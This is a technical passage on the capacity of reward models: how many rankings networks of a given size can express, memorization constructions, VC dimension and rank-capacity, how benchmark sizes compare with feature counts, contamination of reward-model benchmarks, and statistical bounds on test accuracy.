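A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(W·b) different settings. Each setting gives one ranking of a fixed set of responses, so the network can express at most 2^(W·b) rankings, whatever its design.

A reward model with seven billion 16-bit parameters holds 1.12 × 10^11 bits. Specifying one of the n! rankings of n responses takes log₂ n! bits, which reaches that number at about 3.7 billion responses. The model therefore cannot express every ranking of a set larger than that. For smaller sets, this bound does not determine whether it can.

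The precision of the reward can set a much smaller limit. If the network outputs its reward as a 16-bit number, it can produce at most 65,536 different rewards, so any larger set of responses must contain a tie. A 32-bit reward has about 4.3 billion possible values, so it does not reduce the limit of 3.7 billion.

For a linear head, the bit count can be checked against Cover's exact formula for the number of rankings. With ten features and 1,000 responses, the formula gives about 153 bits, and ten 16-bit weights hold 160. With 2,000 responses it gives 171 bits, so rounding the weights to 16 bits removes more than 99.9% of the rankings that exact weights could express.

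### Counting signs

The bit count does not depend on how the network computes its reward. A sharper argument uses the difference in reward between each pair of responses. This difference is a function of the W parameters, and its sign decides which response ranks higher. The n responses give M = n(n − 1)/2 such functions, whose signs together determine the ranking. The number of rankings is therefore at most the number of sign patterns the M functions can produce.

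For a linear head, each function is zero on a hyperplane, and the sign patterns are the cones counted earlier. If the reward is a polynomial in the parameters, the hyperplanes become curved surfaces. A theorem that Warren proved in 1968 limits how many regions such surfaces can create. *Coin Flipping in Dynamic Programming is Almost Useless* (2020) gives it in a convenient form: M polynomials of degree at most D in W variables have at most

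(4eMD/W)^W

patterns of plus and minus signs, provided that M is at least W. Here e is about 2.718. The number of parameters is the exponent, while the number of pairs appears only in the base. For 1,000 responses and ten features, with D = 1, the bound gives 191 bits, compared with the exact 153.

A family of reward models with W parameters, whose rewards are polynomials of degree at most D in those parameters, can express all n! rankings of n responses only if (4eMD/W)^W is at least n!, where M = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of response pairs. For 1,000 responses and D = 1, this requires at least 656 parameters. A linear head actually needs 999, so the bound is about a third too low. Raising the degree to 10 lowers the bound only to 511. For any fixed degree, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of responses.

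*Ordering Candidates via Vantage Points* (2023) proves a similar bound for sums of roots of polynomials, which covers rewards that are sums of distances. Such bounds require some restriction on the functions. Suppose a response has a single feature t and its reward is sin(wt), with one weight w. If the n values of t come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, every ranking is produced by some w, for every n. This is because the angles wt eventually come close to every combination of positions on the circle as w grows. A single weight with unlimited precision can thus express all n! rankings, although by the bit count, expressing them all takes at least log₂ n! bits.

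### Networks with ReLU units

Neural networks are usually not polynomials, but many consist of polynomial pieces. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, apply Warren's theorem to such networks one layer at a time. The same steps work for rankings:

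1. In the first layer, each unit's sum on each response is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. Warren's theorem bounds the number of ways the units can be on or off across all n responses.
2. Among the settings with the same on–off pattern, the sums in the second layer are polynomials of degree 2, and the theorem applies again. Each further layer raises the degree by one.
3. Once every on–off choice is fixed, the rewards are polynomials of degree at most L, where L is the number of layers. Applying the theorem to the M reward differences bounds the number of rankings.

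The product of the bounds for all the layers has a logarithm of at most order W · L · log n when n ≥ L. Since log n! is of order n log n, the family can be rank-realizable on n responses only if W · L is at least of order n. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs at least on the order of n parameters. A very deep network may need far fewer, but it still needs at least on the order of √n because it has no more layers than parameters.

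Transformers, the usual basis of reward models, add attention, which lets each position in a text take in information from other positions. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies hard attention, in which a position attends only to the positions with the highest score. The signs of the differences between scores determine which positions these are, so the list of polynomials must also include those differences. For a text of length T, the limit on the number of yes-or-no outcomes that the network can set freely is then of order W · L · log(TW), which grows only logarithmically with T.

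Real transformers use softmax attention, which weights all positions by exponentials of their scores. Exponentials are not polynomials, so Warren's theorem does not apply. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses theorems about equations that combine polynomials with exponentials. For a fixed architecture, the resulting limit grows at most as the fourth power of the text's length. So unlike the sine, a softmax transformer has a finite limit even with weights of unlimited precision.

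### How few parameters are enough

Results on memorization show that a network of a given size can produce every ranking, which upper bounds do not. They concern how many parameters a network needs to give n inputs any chosen values. A network that can give n responses the values 1 to n in any arrangement can produce every ranking of them.

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) cites a simple construction with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters for n responses with d features. The construction uses d weights to project the responses onto a line where no two coincide, and places the threshold of one ReLU unit just before each response. The ith response activates only the first i units, so the output weight of unit i can set that response's reward without changing the rewards of the earlier ones.

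In the earlier example of three responses with a single feature of 1, 2 and 3, no linear reward puts the middle response first. The reward

max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) − 3 max(0, x − 2)

gives them 1, 3 and 2, which puts the middle response on top. Other output weights produce the other rankings.

If the responses are in general position, the hidden layer can be much smaller. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) cites a result that 4⌈n/d⌉ units, with n/d rounded up, are enough to give n responses with d features any real values. For 16,000 responses with 2,048 features, this is 32 units, or about 65,600 weights. The head in *OR Else* was trained on at most 16,000 responses and had about fifteen times that many weights, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to explain its low accuracy on its training pairs.

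Vardi and colleagues show that a deep network can manage with far fewer parameters, about √n up to logarithmic factors, if the responses are not too close together and d is at most of order √n. Their network stores information about many responses in each weight. For a million responses, it uses about 4,500 groups of 224. One number per group lists the values to assign, at 20 bits each, and another lists where the responses lie on the line. To score a response, the network selects the pair of numbers for its group and reads them piece by piece until it finds that response. For networks limited to L layers, a version of the construction uses about n/L parameters, which matches the lower bound from counting signs, up to logarithmic factors.

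Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that transformers also need only about √N parameters to assign labels to N texts, and that this number depends little on the texts' length.

These savings apply to whole-number labels, which are all a ranking needs. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a ReLU network needs a number of parameters proportional to N to match arbitrary real values at N points. A deep network with exact weights can therefore need far fewer parameters to produce every ranking than to produce every possible set of rewards.

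The savings also depend on very long numbers. In the example with a million responses, the number that lists one group's values has about 4,500 bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that memorizing N inputs with N^(1−ε) parameters requires on the order of N^ε bits per parameter, up to logarithms, for ε between 0 and ½. With 16-bit weights, the bit count implies that a million responses need at least 1.16 million parameters.

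### VC dimension and rank-capacity

The usual measure of a model family's capacity is its *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which the family can produce every combination of answers. For reward models, each question is whether response A gets a higher reward than response B. A family with VC dimension v can produce all 2^v outcomes for some set of v comparisons, but cannot produce every outcome for any set of v + 1. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues show that the largest VC dimension lies between constant multiples of W · L · log(W/L) and W · L · log W.

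Rank-capacity requires more, since the family must put the same set of responses in every order. The terms rank-realizable and rank-capacity come from *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026). Rank-capacity is at most one more than the VC dimension, although the paper states that results about VC dimension do not extend to rank-capacity. Suppose a family can put R responses in every order, and compare response 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on. Any combination of outcomes for these R − 1 comparisons agrees with at least one ranking, so the family can produce every combination, and its VC dimension is at least R − 1. For a linear head on d features, the rank-capacity is d + 1 and the VC dimension is d.

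A family of reward models can have a large VC dimension on pairwise comparisons and still be unable to rank any three responses in every order. Suppose 20 responses form ten pairs, with both rewards in each pair always far above both rewards in the next. The family can choose independently which response in each pair scores higher, so its VC dimension is at least ten. But any three responses include two from different pairs, whose order never changes. The family can therefore express 2^10 = 1,024 of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 rankings of these responses.

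A reward model family that cannot put even small subsets of the responses in every order can express only a small fraction of all possible rankings. Cibulka and Kynčl (2011), in *Tight bounds on the maximum size of a set of permutations*, study sets of rankings in which the largest subset that appears in every order has size k. For k = 2, an earlier theorem by Raz limits the number of rankings of n items to Cⁿ for some constant C. For any larger fixed k, they prove that the maximum number of rankings grows slightly faster than any such exponential, but much more slowly than n!. The number of bits needed to name a ranking in such a set is therefore nearly proportional to n, instead of n log n for an arbitrary ranking.

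### Extra weights that add no rankings

Two model families with the same number of weights can produce very different sets of rankings. Karagulle and colleagues show this for formulas that score a robot's movements. In these formulas, the score for "this and that" is the smaller of two weighted values, and the score for "this or that" is the larger. The same formulas could score responses on two qualities x and y, such as accuracy and clarity.

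Consider the reward min(w₁x, w₂y) with positive weights, and four items with these values of x and y:

A = (8, 1/8), B = (2, 1/2), C = (1/2, 2), D = (1/8, 8).

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. As the ratio moves from one extreme to the other, each of the six pairs swaps once, so at most seven of the 24 rankings are possible. Karagulle and colleagues list seven for this example, but these numbers give only six, because A swaps with D at the same ratio as B swaps with C. Changing A's second value from 1/8 to 1/9 separates the two swaps and gives seven.

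Joining two copies of the formula with "and" doubles the number of weights:

min(min(w₁x, w₂y), min(w₃x, w₄y)).

But this is the same as min(ax, by), where a is the smaller of w₁ and w₃ and b is the smaller of w₂ and w₄. The extra weights add no rankings. Joining the copies with "or" instead gives

max(min(w₁x, w₂y), min(w₃x, w₄y)),

which can produce all 24. With the weights 4, 0.45, 0.15 and 6.4, the items A, B, C and D get the rewards 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, so the ranking is C, A, D, B. In this range each weight controls the reward of one item: w₁ sets D's, w₂ sets C's, w₃ sets B's and w₄ sets A's. Any four rewards between 1/4 and 1 are possible, in any order.

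Karagulle and colleagues turn this idea into a test for rank-realizability. The test searches for weights that give every item a reward of exactly 1, with a different weight determining each item's reward and all other terms staying a margin away from affecting it. If such weights exist, changing each of them slightly moves one reward at a time, which can produce any ranking. The search is a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This avoids checking all n! rankings. If the test succeeds, the formula is rank-realizable on those items, but if it fails, the formula may still be rank-realizable.

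The same programme finds a lower bound on the rank-capacity by also choosing the items. Karagulle and colleagues did this for several formulas that are equivalent in ordinary logic. The formulas all mean "x or y is satisfied", which is scored as max(w₁x, w₂y), and differ only in how they repeat that statement.

| Formula | Weights on x and y | Lower bound on rank-capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2 | 2 |
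| Two copies joined by "or" | 4 | 2 |
| Two copies joined by "and" | 4 | 4 |
| Two "or" pairs joined by "and" | 8 | 4 |
| Four copies joined by "and" | 8 | 8 |
| Two copies of the formula with two "or" pairs, joined by "or" | 16 | 6 |

The formula with 16 weights has a lower bound of 6, while one with eight weights has a lower bound of 8. Half of the 16 weights are redundant because, as in the earlier example, nesting one "or" directly inside another adds nothing. The last column lists only the lower bounds that the test could certify, so the true rank-capacities may be higher.

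In the main experiment, a robot must visit one of two regions within ten seconds, reach a third region within the next ten and avoid an unsafe area throughout. Karagulle and colleagues generated twelve paths that complete the task and tested whether the task's formula could rank them in every order. The test failed, which they attribute to some paths being so similar that they are hard to reorder, but a failed test does not prove that any ranking is impossible. For the same formula, the search for a lower bound found a set of 45 signals that the formula can rank in every order, and stopped there because larger problems exceeded the one-hour time limit. The signals need not be paths a real robot could follow, so the number of actual paths the formula can fully reorder may be smaller.

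The same difficulty arises for a reward model when a language model writes several similar responses to one prompt. A high rank-capacity means that the reward model can produce every ordering of some set of that size, but not necessarily of the set a developer has.

### What training finds

The constructions above set the weights by hand, while a reward model learns its weights by gradient descent. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training can find a solution that memorizes N inputs with far fewer than N parameters.

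In measurements, transformers store much less than the bounds allow. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier estimates of about 2 and 3.6 bits of memorized information per parameter. If rankings could be stored at the same rates, a model with seven billion parameters could store one ranking of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 billion responses, compared with the limit of 3.7 billion for 16-bit parameters. The estimates also depend on how long the model trains. In one of the earlier studies, a transformer that saw each fact 1,000 times stored 2 bits per parameter, while one that saw each fact 100 times stored only 1.

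Basareh and colleagues trained small transformers on random facts for up to 40,000 passes over the data and searched for the best training settings at each size. Across sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed to memorize N facts grew only with the logarithm of N. This is consistent with the bit count, because their models have a separate trained vector for each entity, and the number of entities grew with the number of facts. Depth helped less than theory allows. At fixed width, the parameter count W is proportional to the number of layers L, so W · L grows as L², but the number of facts that training could fit grew only roughly as L^0.65.

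The comparisons in a typical dataset take up little of a reward model's capacity, and training can fit most of them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of human preferences, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and Community Alignment with 137,000. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the 22.5 million parameters they adjusted can hold 45 million bits, nearly 800 times the 57,900 needed to record the outcome of every PRISM pair. For each dataset, they trained 25 models on different subsets, so that each pair was used to train 20 of them.

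After three passes over the data, the models ranked most of their training pairs correctly and fit them better than after one pass. But their accuracy on pairs from users outside the training data fell slightly, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

Verhoeven and colleagues also examined the pairs that the models fitted only after training on them. In many of these, the user strongly preferred one response. This may be partly because the training objective on PRISM rewarded larger gaps for such pairs, but the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the objective had no such term. Other memorized pairs were exceptions to simple patterns, such as a user preferring the shorter response or a refusal. On new pairs, the models went back to favouring length and compliance. The network can express the exceptions, but it memorized them individually and did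 not learn when a short answer or a refusal is better.

Developers may also stop training long before a model fits everything it can express. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, reports that reward models memorized their training data so strongly that their performance collapsed on a second pass. Its developers therefore trained their reward model for one pass on about four million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

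## Fitting a whole benchmark with one set of weights

A benchmark for reward models contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, each with a few responses and labels marking the better ones. A linear head on thousands of features can put the responses to any one prompt in any order, because its rank-capacity is one more than its number of features. But the same weights have to order the responses to every prompt, and weights that order one prompt's responses correctly may misorder another's.

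A *joint pattern* is a list of rankings, one for each prompt. It is expressible if a single weight vector produces every ranking in the list. With M prompts and k responses to each, there are (k!)^M joint patterns.

### Two prompts with three responses each

Suppose the responses to one prompt have the feature vectors A = (4, 1), B = (3, 3) and C = (1, 4), and the responses to another have P = (3, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (1, 3). A linear head can express all six rankings of either prompt alone, so there are 36 possible joint rankings. Each prompt has three pairs of responses, and the two responses in a pair score equally when the weights lie on a particular line through the origin of weight space. The six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, so a linear head can express at most 12 of the 36.

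Turning the weight vector through a full circle gives all 12:

| Ranking of the A, B, C prompt | Possible rankings of the P, Q, R prompt |
|---|---|
| A B C | PRQ, PQR, QPR |
| B A C | PRQ, RPQ |
| B C A | RPQ |
| C B A | RPQ, RQP, QRP |
| C A B | QRP, QPR |
| A C B | QPR |

If raters want the order A, C, B, the weights must lie in a sector about 18 degrees wide, and every weight vector in that sector ranks the other prompt's responses Q, P, R.

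Twelve is the maximum for this case. If shifting A, B and C by the same vector gave P, Q and R, the differences between responses would be the same for both prompts, and so would the three lines. The head could then express only six joint patterns, and the two rankings would always match.

### The number of joint patterns

M prompts with k responses each have N = M · k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one hyperplane. The bound on the regions that N hyperplanes can create therefore also limits the number of joint patterns, for any layout, to

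2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)].

With three features, the example has N = 6 and the bound is 32. The true number for features in general position is 28, because the three pairs within a prompt are not independent.

The exact number comes from the same polynomial as Gould's formula for one prompt, (1 + t)(1 + 2t)…(1 + (k − 1)t). In general position, ties in one prompt combine freely with ties in another until they use up all d dimensions, so the polynomials of the M prompts multiply. If Wⱼ is the coefficient of tʲ in the product, the number of joint patterns is

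2 (W₍d−1₎ + W₍d−3₎ + W₍d−5₎ + …).

For the example, the product is (1 + 3t + 2t²)² = 1 + 6t + 13t² + 12t³ + 4t⁴. Two features give 2 × 6 = 12 joint patterns, three give 2 × (13 + 1) = 28, and four give 2 × (12 + 6) = 36, which is every possible pattern.

The head can express every joint pattern if and only if the M(k − 1) differences between each prompt's last response and its other responses are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ M(k − 1). If they are independent, the head can give them any reward gaps, for the same reason as with a single prompt.

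If they are linearly dependent, some combination of them adds up to the zero vector. Written in terms of the responses, this combination has coefficients that add up to zero within each prompt, like the balances that rule out rankings for a single prompt. No weights can then rank the responses with positive coefficients above all the others in every prompt.

Cover's coin flips also extend to several prompts. Each prompt has k − 1 coins, which land heads with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/k. One fair coin is left out across all the prompts. The share of joint patterns that the reward head can express is the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails. A prompt with k responses adds k − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) tails on average, which is 0.5 for pairs and about 1.92 for groups of four. The share therefore falls below one half when d is below about 0.5 features per prompt for pairs, or 1.92 for groups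 of four.

### Cover's theorem for pairwise comparisons

When every prompt has just two responses, a joint pattern is a list of N yes-or-no outcomes, one for each pair. Let zᵢ be the difference between the two feature vectors of pair i. The head prefers one response if w·zᵢ is positive and the other if it is negative. If any d or fewer of the difference vectors are linearly independent, the number of outcomes that a linear head can express is

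C(N, d) = 2 [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)].

Here C(N, d) on the left is the count itself, and the terms on the right are the usual binomial coefficients.

Cover published this function-counting theorem in 1965 as a result about pattern recognition, two years before his theorem on rankings. The geometry is older. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron (1967) credit Steiner with the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826 and Schläfli with the general case later in the century.

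Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that works like the one for rankings but adds one pair at a time. The hyperplane on which the new pair ties passes through C(N, d − 1) of the old cones and splits each in two. Hence

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

Repeated use of this recurrence gives the formula.

If N is at most d, the sum contains every binomial coefficient of N − 1, which add up to 2^(N−1). Doubling gives 2^N, so the head can express every outcome. If N = 2d, the sum contains half of the binomial coefficients of 2d − 1, which by symmetry add up to half the total, so the head can express exactly half of all outcomes.

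*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), an earlier report on the same work, considers pairs with random labels that arrive one at a time until no weights fit them all. With d weights, the number of pairs fitted before that point has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get d tails, so its average is 2d. Cover therefore proposed 2d, or two random labels per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear unit. The fraction of labellings that can be fitted drops steeply around 2d pairs. A head with 4,096 features can fit 99.95% of the possible labellings of 7,900 pairs, but only 0.04% of those of 8,500 pairs.

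By the same theorem, a linear head can produce every combination of outcomes on d independent comparisons, so its VC dimension is at least d. For d + 1 comparisons in general position, the formula gives only 2^(d+1) − 2 of the 2^(d+1) possible outcomes. No other set of d + 1 comparisons allows every outcome either, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions have some combination c₁z₁ + … + c₍d+1₎z₍d+1₎ equal to zero with coefficients that are not all zero, and no weights can give every w·zᵢ the same sign as its coefficient. The VC dimension is therefore exactly d.

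### Benchmark sizes and feature counts

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, consists of 2,985 pairs. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) breaks them down into 358 for general chat, 456 for harder chat, 740 for reasoning and 1,431 for safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, of which 1,763 come with one correct response and three wrong ones. The table below omits the other 102, called Ties, which have several correct answers.

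RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a reward model from content, has 1,327 prompts with three good and three bad responses each, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that JudgeBench has 620 pairs and that the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses for the whole of PPE, which leaves 16,038 pairs for the part based on human preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark of 13,164 prompts. It pairs each set of four responses with 12 different prompts, each of which makes one particular response the right choice.

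| Benchmark | Prompts | Responses to each | Features that allow every joint pattern | Features that allow half of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 620 | 2 | 620 | 310 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 2 | 2,985 | 1,493 |
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 1,763 | 4 | 5,289 | 3,379 |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 6 | 6,635 | 4,711 |
| PPE, human preferences | 16,038 | 2 | 16,038 | 8,019 |
| RMGAP | 13,164 | 4 | 39,492 | 25,231 |
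| PPE, correctness | 2,555 | 32 | 79,205 | 71,391 |

A reward model usually has as many features as the width of its underlying language model, which is 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B, 3,072 for Llama-3.2-3B, 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 4,608 for Gemma-2-27B and 8,192 for Llama-3.1-70B. The best reward models that Malik and colleagues tested include ones built on each of these language models except Llama-3.2-1B.

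If the feature differences are independent, a linear head on any of these models could score perfectly on JudgeBench whatever the labels were. With at least 3,072 features, it could do the same on RewardBench. Only Llama-3.1-70B, with 8,192 features, has enough to guarantee this for RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and none of the models has enough for the other three benchmarks.

A head that falls short of the guarantee can still fit almost anything. With 2,048 features, the head fails to fit fewer than one in 10^93 of the possible labellings of RewardBench. With 4,096 features, it can produce practically every joint pattern on RewardBench 2. The labels there are even easier to fit because they only identify the best response and don't rank the other three.

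Fitting a head directly to a benchmark's pairs raises its score even when a perfect fit is impossible. With 4,096 features, a head can almost always fit 8,000 of the 16,038 PPE pairs even if the labels are random, and it will get about half of the rest right by chance, for a total of about 75%. The well-trained reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments, which all use 4,096 features, scored lower on the PPE pairs with their real labels, between 59.5% and 63.5%.

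This assumes exact arithmetic. Real features vary mostly along a few directions, so some of these fits would need very large weights to produce even tiny reward gaps. But most developers train the whole network, which can fit far more than its last layer alone.

Nasipuri and colleagues fitted one linear reward to preferences over 2,000 responses to 500 questions. Four responses per question give 1,500 differences, but their largest head had 500 features, too few to express every ordering. With Bradley–Terry training, 25.71% of the group's preferences came out in the wrong order with 150 features and 20.50% with 500. Such errors also depend on the training method. On a dataset of group deliberations, a method that penalizes each wrongly ordered pair directly made 16% fewer errors than Bradley–Terry training with the same kind of linear reward.

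### Capacity does not help a model that never saw the labels

The counts describe what a head could do if a developer fitted it to the benchmark, so they do not explain the score of a model that never saw the benchmark. Suppose someone replaced RewardBench's labels with coin flips after a reward model had finished training. The model's expected score would be 50% however many features it had, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If a developer then refitted a head with at least 2,985 independent features to the coin flips, it would score 100%. A score of 95% on the real labels is therefore strong evidence of agreement with them if the model never saw them, but almost no evidence if a developer fitted the model to them.

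Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different settings and reported the best score for each combination of base model and training data. Choosing one model out of 120 uses at most seven bits of information about the labels. If the labels of RewardBench 2 were random, the best of 120 independent models would score about 28%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Choosing among this many models cannot produce a high score, but it can change the order of models that are a point or two apart.

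*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) avoids this problem by developing written guidance for a language model judge on 500 of the 1,763 RewardBench 2 cases and reporting scores only on the other 1,263.

### Contamination of reward-model benchmarks

Contamination means that benchmark data is in the training data. Lambert describes the usual check, which searches the training set for word sequences that also occur in the test set.

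Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, ran such a check on their own data after the RewardBench team warned them of an overlap. Their training set of about 80,000 pairs shared sequences of more than seven words with 673 RewardBench prompts. Two other widely used preference datasets, Preference 700K and Nectar, overlapped with 800 and 381 prompts respectively. Most of the overlap in the Skywork data came from prompts written by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which the RewardBench team suspected had been trained on the benchmark's prompts.

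Liu and colleagues then removed the affected pairs and trained again. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that there were 4,957 of these pairs. The scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. If the overlap had inflated the scores, removing it should have lowered them. One possible reason it didn't is that the training data shared prompts with the benchmark but not labelled responses. A pair of other responses to the same prompt constrains the weights along a different direction, so it need not help the model rank the benchmark's pair. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's labels.

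They later raised the scores to 95.5 and 96.8 with further filtering and some added data, but wrote that they could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or a better reward signal.

Other evidence suggests that developers have tuned their models towards RewardBench, at least indirectly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when the reward models were used to train a language model. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agreed less for other developers' models than for those Malik's team had trained, and took this as a possible sign that developers had optimized for the older benchmark. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that RewardBench scores are close to the ceiling and that the benchmark's design favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

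Leading models also score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. That gap is weaker evidence of tuning, because picking the best of four responses is harder than picking the better of two.

RewardBench 2 was designed to reduce the risk. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts against 20 common evaluations and found no overlap. Among other precautions, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) builds its test set from data that developers normally leave out of training and excludes reward models known to have trained on similar data.

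Contamination can also come from the underlying language model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four public base models continue writing after they had answered a test question, and counted how often they reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, and 35% of the main set of GPQA, a science test. Counting leaked questions as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models.

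The experiment did not cover reward models, but some reward model benchmarks reuse its questions. PPE's correctness part includes GPQA, and its labels depend on whether an answer is right, so a reward model whose base model had memorized the answers could score well by recall. RMGAP takes its coding prompts from HumanEval, but a memorized solution would help less there because the right choice depends on the style the prompt asks for.

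## What agreement on a fixed set says about new responses

People use a benchmark to judge how a reward model will rank responses that are not in it. Suppose a linear head on d features ranks n responses exactly as raters do. Every weight vector in one cone gives that ranking, so the agreement shows only that the head's weights lie in that cone. A new response adds n hyperplanes, each made up of the weights that score it equal to one of the old responses. Each hyperplane that passes through the cone leaves one comparison undetermined, because some weights in the cone put the new response above the old one and others put it below.

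### Where a new response can land

By the proof of Cover's recurrence, each new hyperplane passes through Q(n, d − 1) of the Q(n, d) cones in general position, and a cone that m of them pass through leaves the new response m + 1 places. The average number of places over all the cones is therefore

1 + n · Q(n, d − 1) / Q(n, d),

and the share of the n comparisons with old responses that stay open is Q(n, d − 1)/Q(n, d). For ten old responses:

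| Features | Average number of places for the new response | Share of comparisons left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.52 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.92 | 9% |
| 5 | 2.48 | 15% |
| 6 | 3.30 | 23% |
| 7 | 4.54 | 35% |
| 8 | 6.43 | 54% |
| 9 | 9 | 80% |
| 10 or more | 11 | 100% |

A head with two features that ranks ten responses correctly has almost no freedom in where it ranks an eleventh, while a head with ten or more features can rank it anywhere. Ten responses have only nine independent differences, so the weights can move in a direction that leaves the reward gaps between those responses unchanged but raises or lowers the new response by any amount. A head with 4,096 features can therefore agree with raters on 4,096 responses to a prompt and still rank the next one anywhere.

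The average counts every ranking once, but large cones are more likely to be cut than small ones. In the earlier example with A = (4, 1), B = (3, 3), C = (1, 4) and D = (0, 0), D has four possible places if the other three rank A, B, C or C, B, A, and one place otherwise, for an average of two over the six rankings. The cones for those two rankings cover about 80% of weight directions, so the average for a randomly drawn weight vector is about 3.4.

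The same reasoning applies to most benchmarks, which consist of pairs from different prompts. If a head has fitted N pairs in general position, the share of cones that do not determine the outcome of a new pair is the number of outcome combinations that d − 1 features allow on the N pairs, divided by the number that d features allow. This share is 100% while N is below d and stays close to that until N reaches about 2d. Beyond that it is roughly d/(N − d), because the sum of binomial coefficients is dominated by its last terms, each about (N − d)/d times the one before.

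A head with 3,072 features that gets all 2,985 RewardBench pairs right could therefore still get any given new pair wrong. Fitting the 16,038 human-preference pairs of PPE would leave the order of about 15% of new pairs undetermined for a head with 2,048 features and 34% for one with 4,096. For the larger head, it takes about 45,000 pairs to reduce that share to 10% and about 414,000 to reduce it to 1%.

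This result covers only what agreement on the fixed set guarantees. Training does not pick an arbitrary point in the cone, and weights near the middle may agree with people on most new pairs even when weights near the edge do not. The result also averages over all possible outcomes, most of which look random, whereas real preferences follow patterns.

When a reward model has few features, its ranking of a small set of responses can determine most of its ranking of a much larger set. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies users who rank responses by distance from an ideal point. If m responses, drawn at random from n, are ranked correctly, any expressible ranking that agrees on those m misorders, on average, a fraction of all pairs on the order of d/m², where d is the number of features. Doubling m therefore cuts the expected errors to about a quarter.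 The result assumes that all expressible rankings are equally likely.

### Testing a finished model

None of these counts matter if the developer trains a reward model first and then tests it once on fresh pairs. The model has one setting of its weights, and each test pair is a yes-or-no trial of that setting. If the N pairs are independent draws from the same source as future pairs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by ε or more to

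2e^(−2Nε²).

For the measured agreement rate to be within two percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, N must be at least ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 pairs. Getting within one point takes about 18,400.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an accuracy near 50%, so its margin is wide for accurate models. For a model that is right 95% of the time on RewardBench, it gives a margin of 2.5 points, while the usual normal approximation gives 0.8 points.

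Pairs that share responses are not independent, so the number of pairs overstates the evidence. Suppose a test set pools m good and n bad responses and scores the model on all mn good–bad pairs. The share it ranks correctly is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005) proves that the inequality then holds with mn/(m + n) in place of N. A thousand good and a thousand bad responses make a million pairs, but the guarantee is the same as for 500 independent pairs, about six percentage points either way. The actual sampling error may be much smaller, since this bound also covers the worst case.

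### Choosing among several models

A developer who tests K models and keeps the best has a weaker guarantee for its score. The chance that at least one of the K scores is off by ε is at most K times the chance for a single model, so the margin at 95% confidence becomes

√((ln K + ln 40) / 2N).

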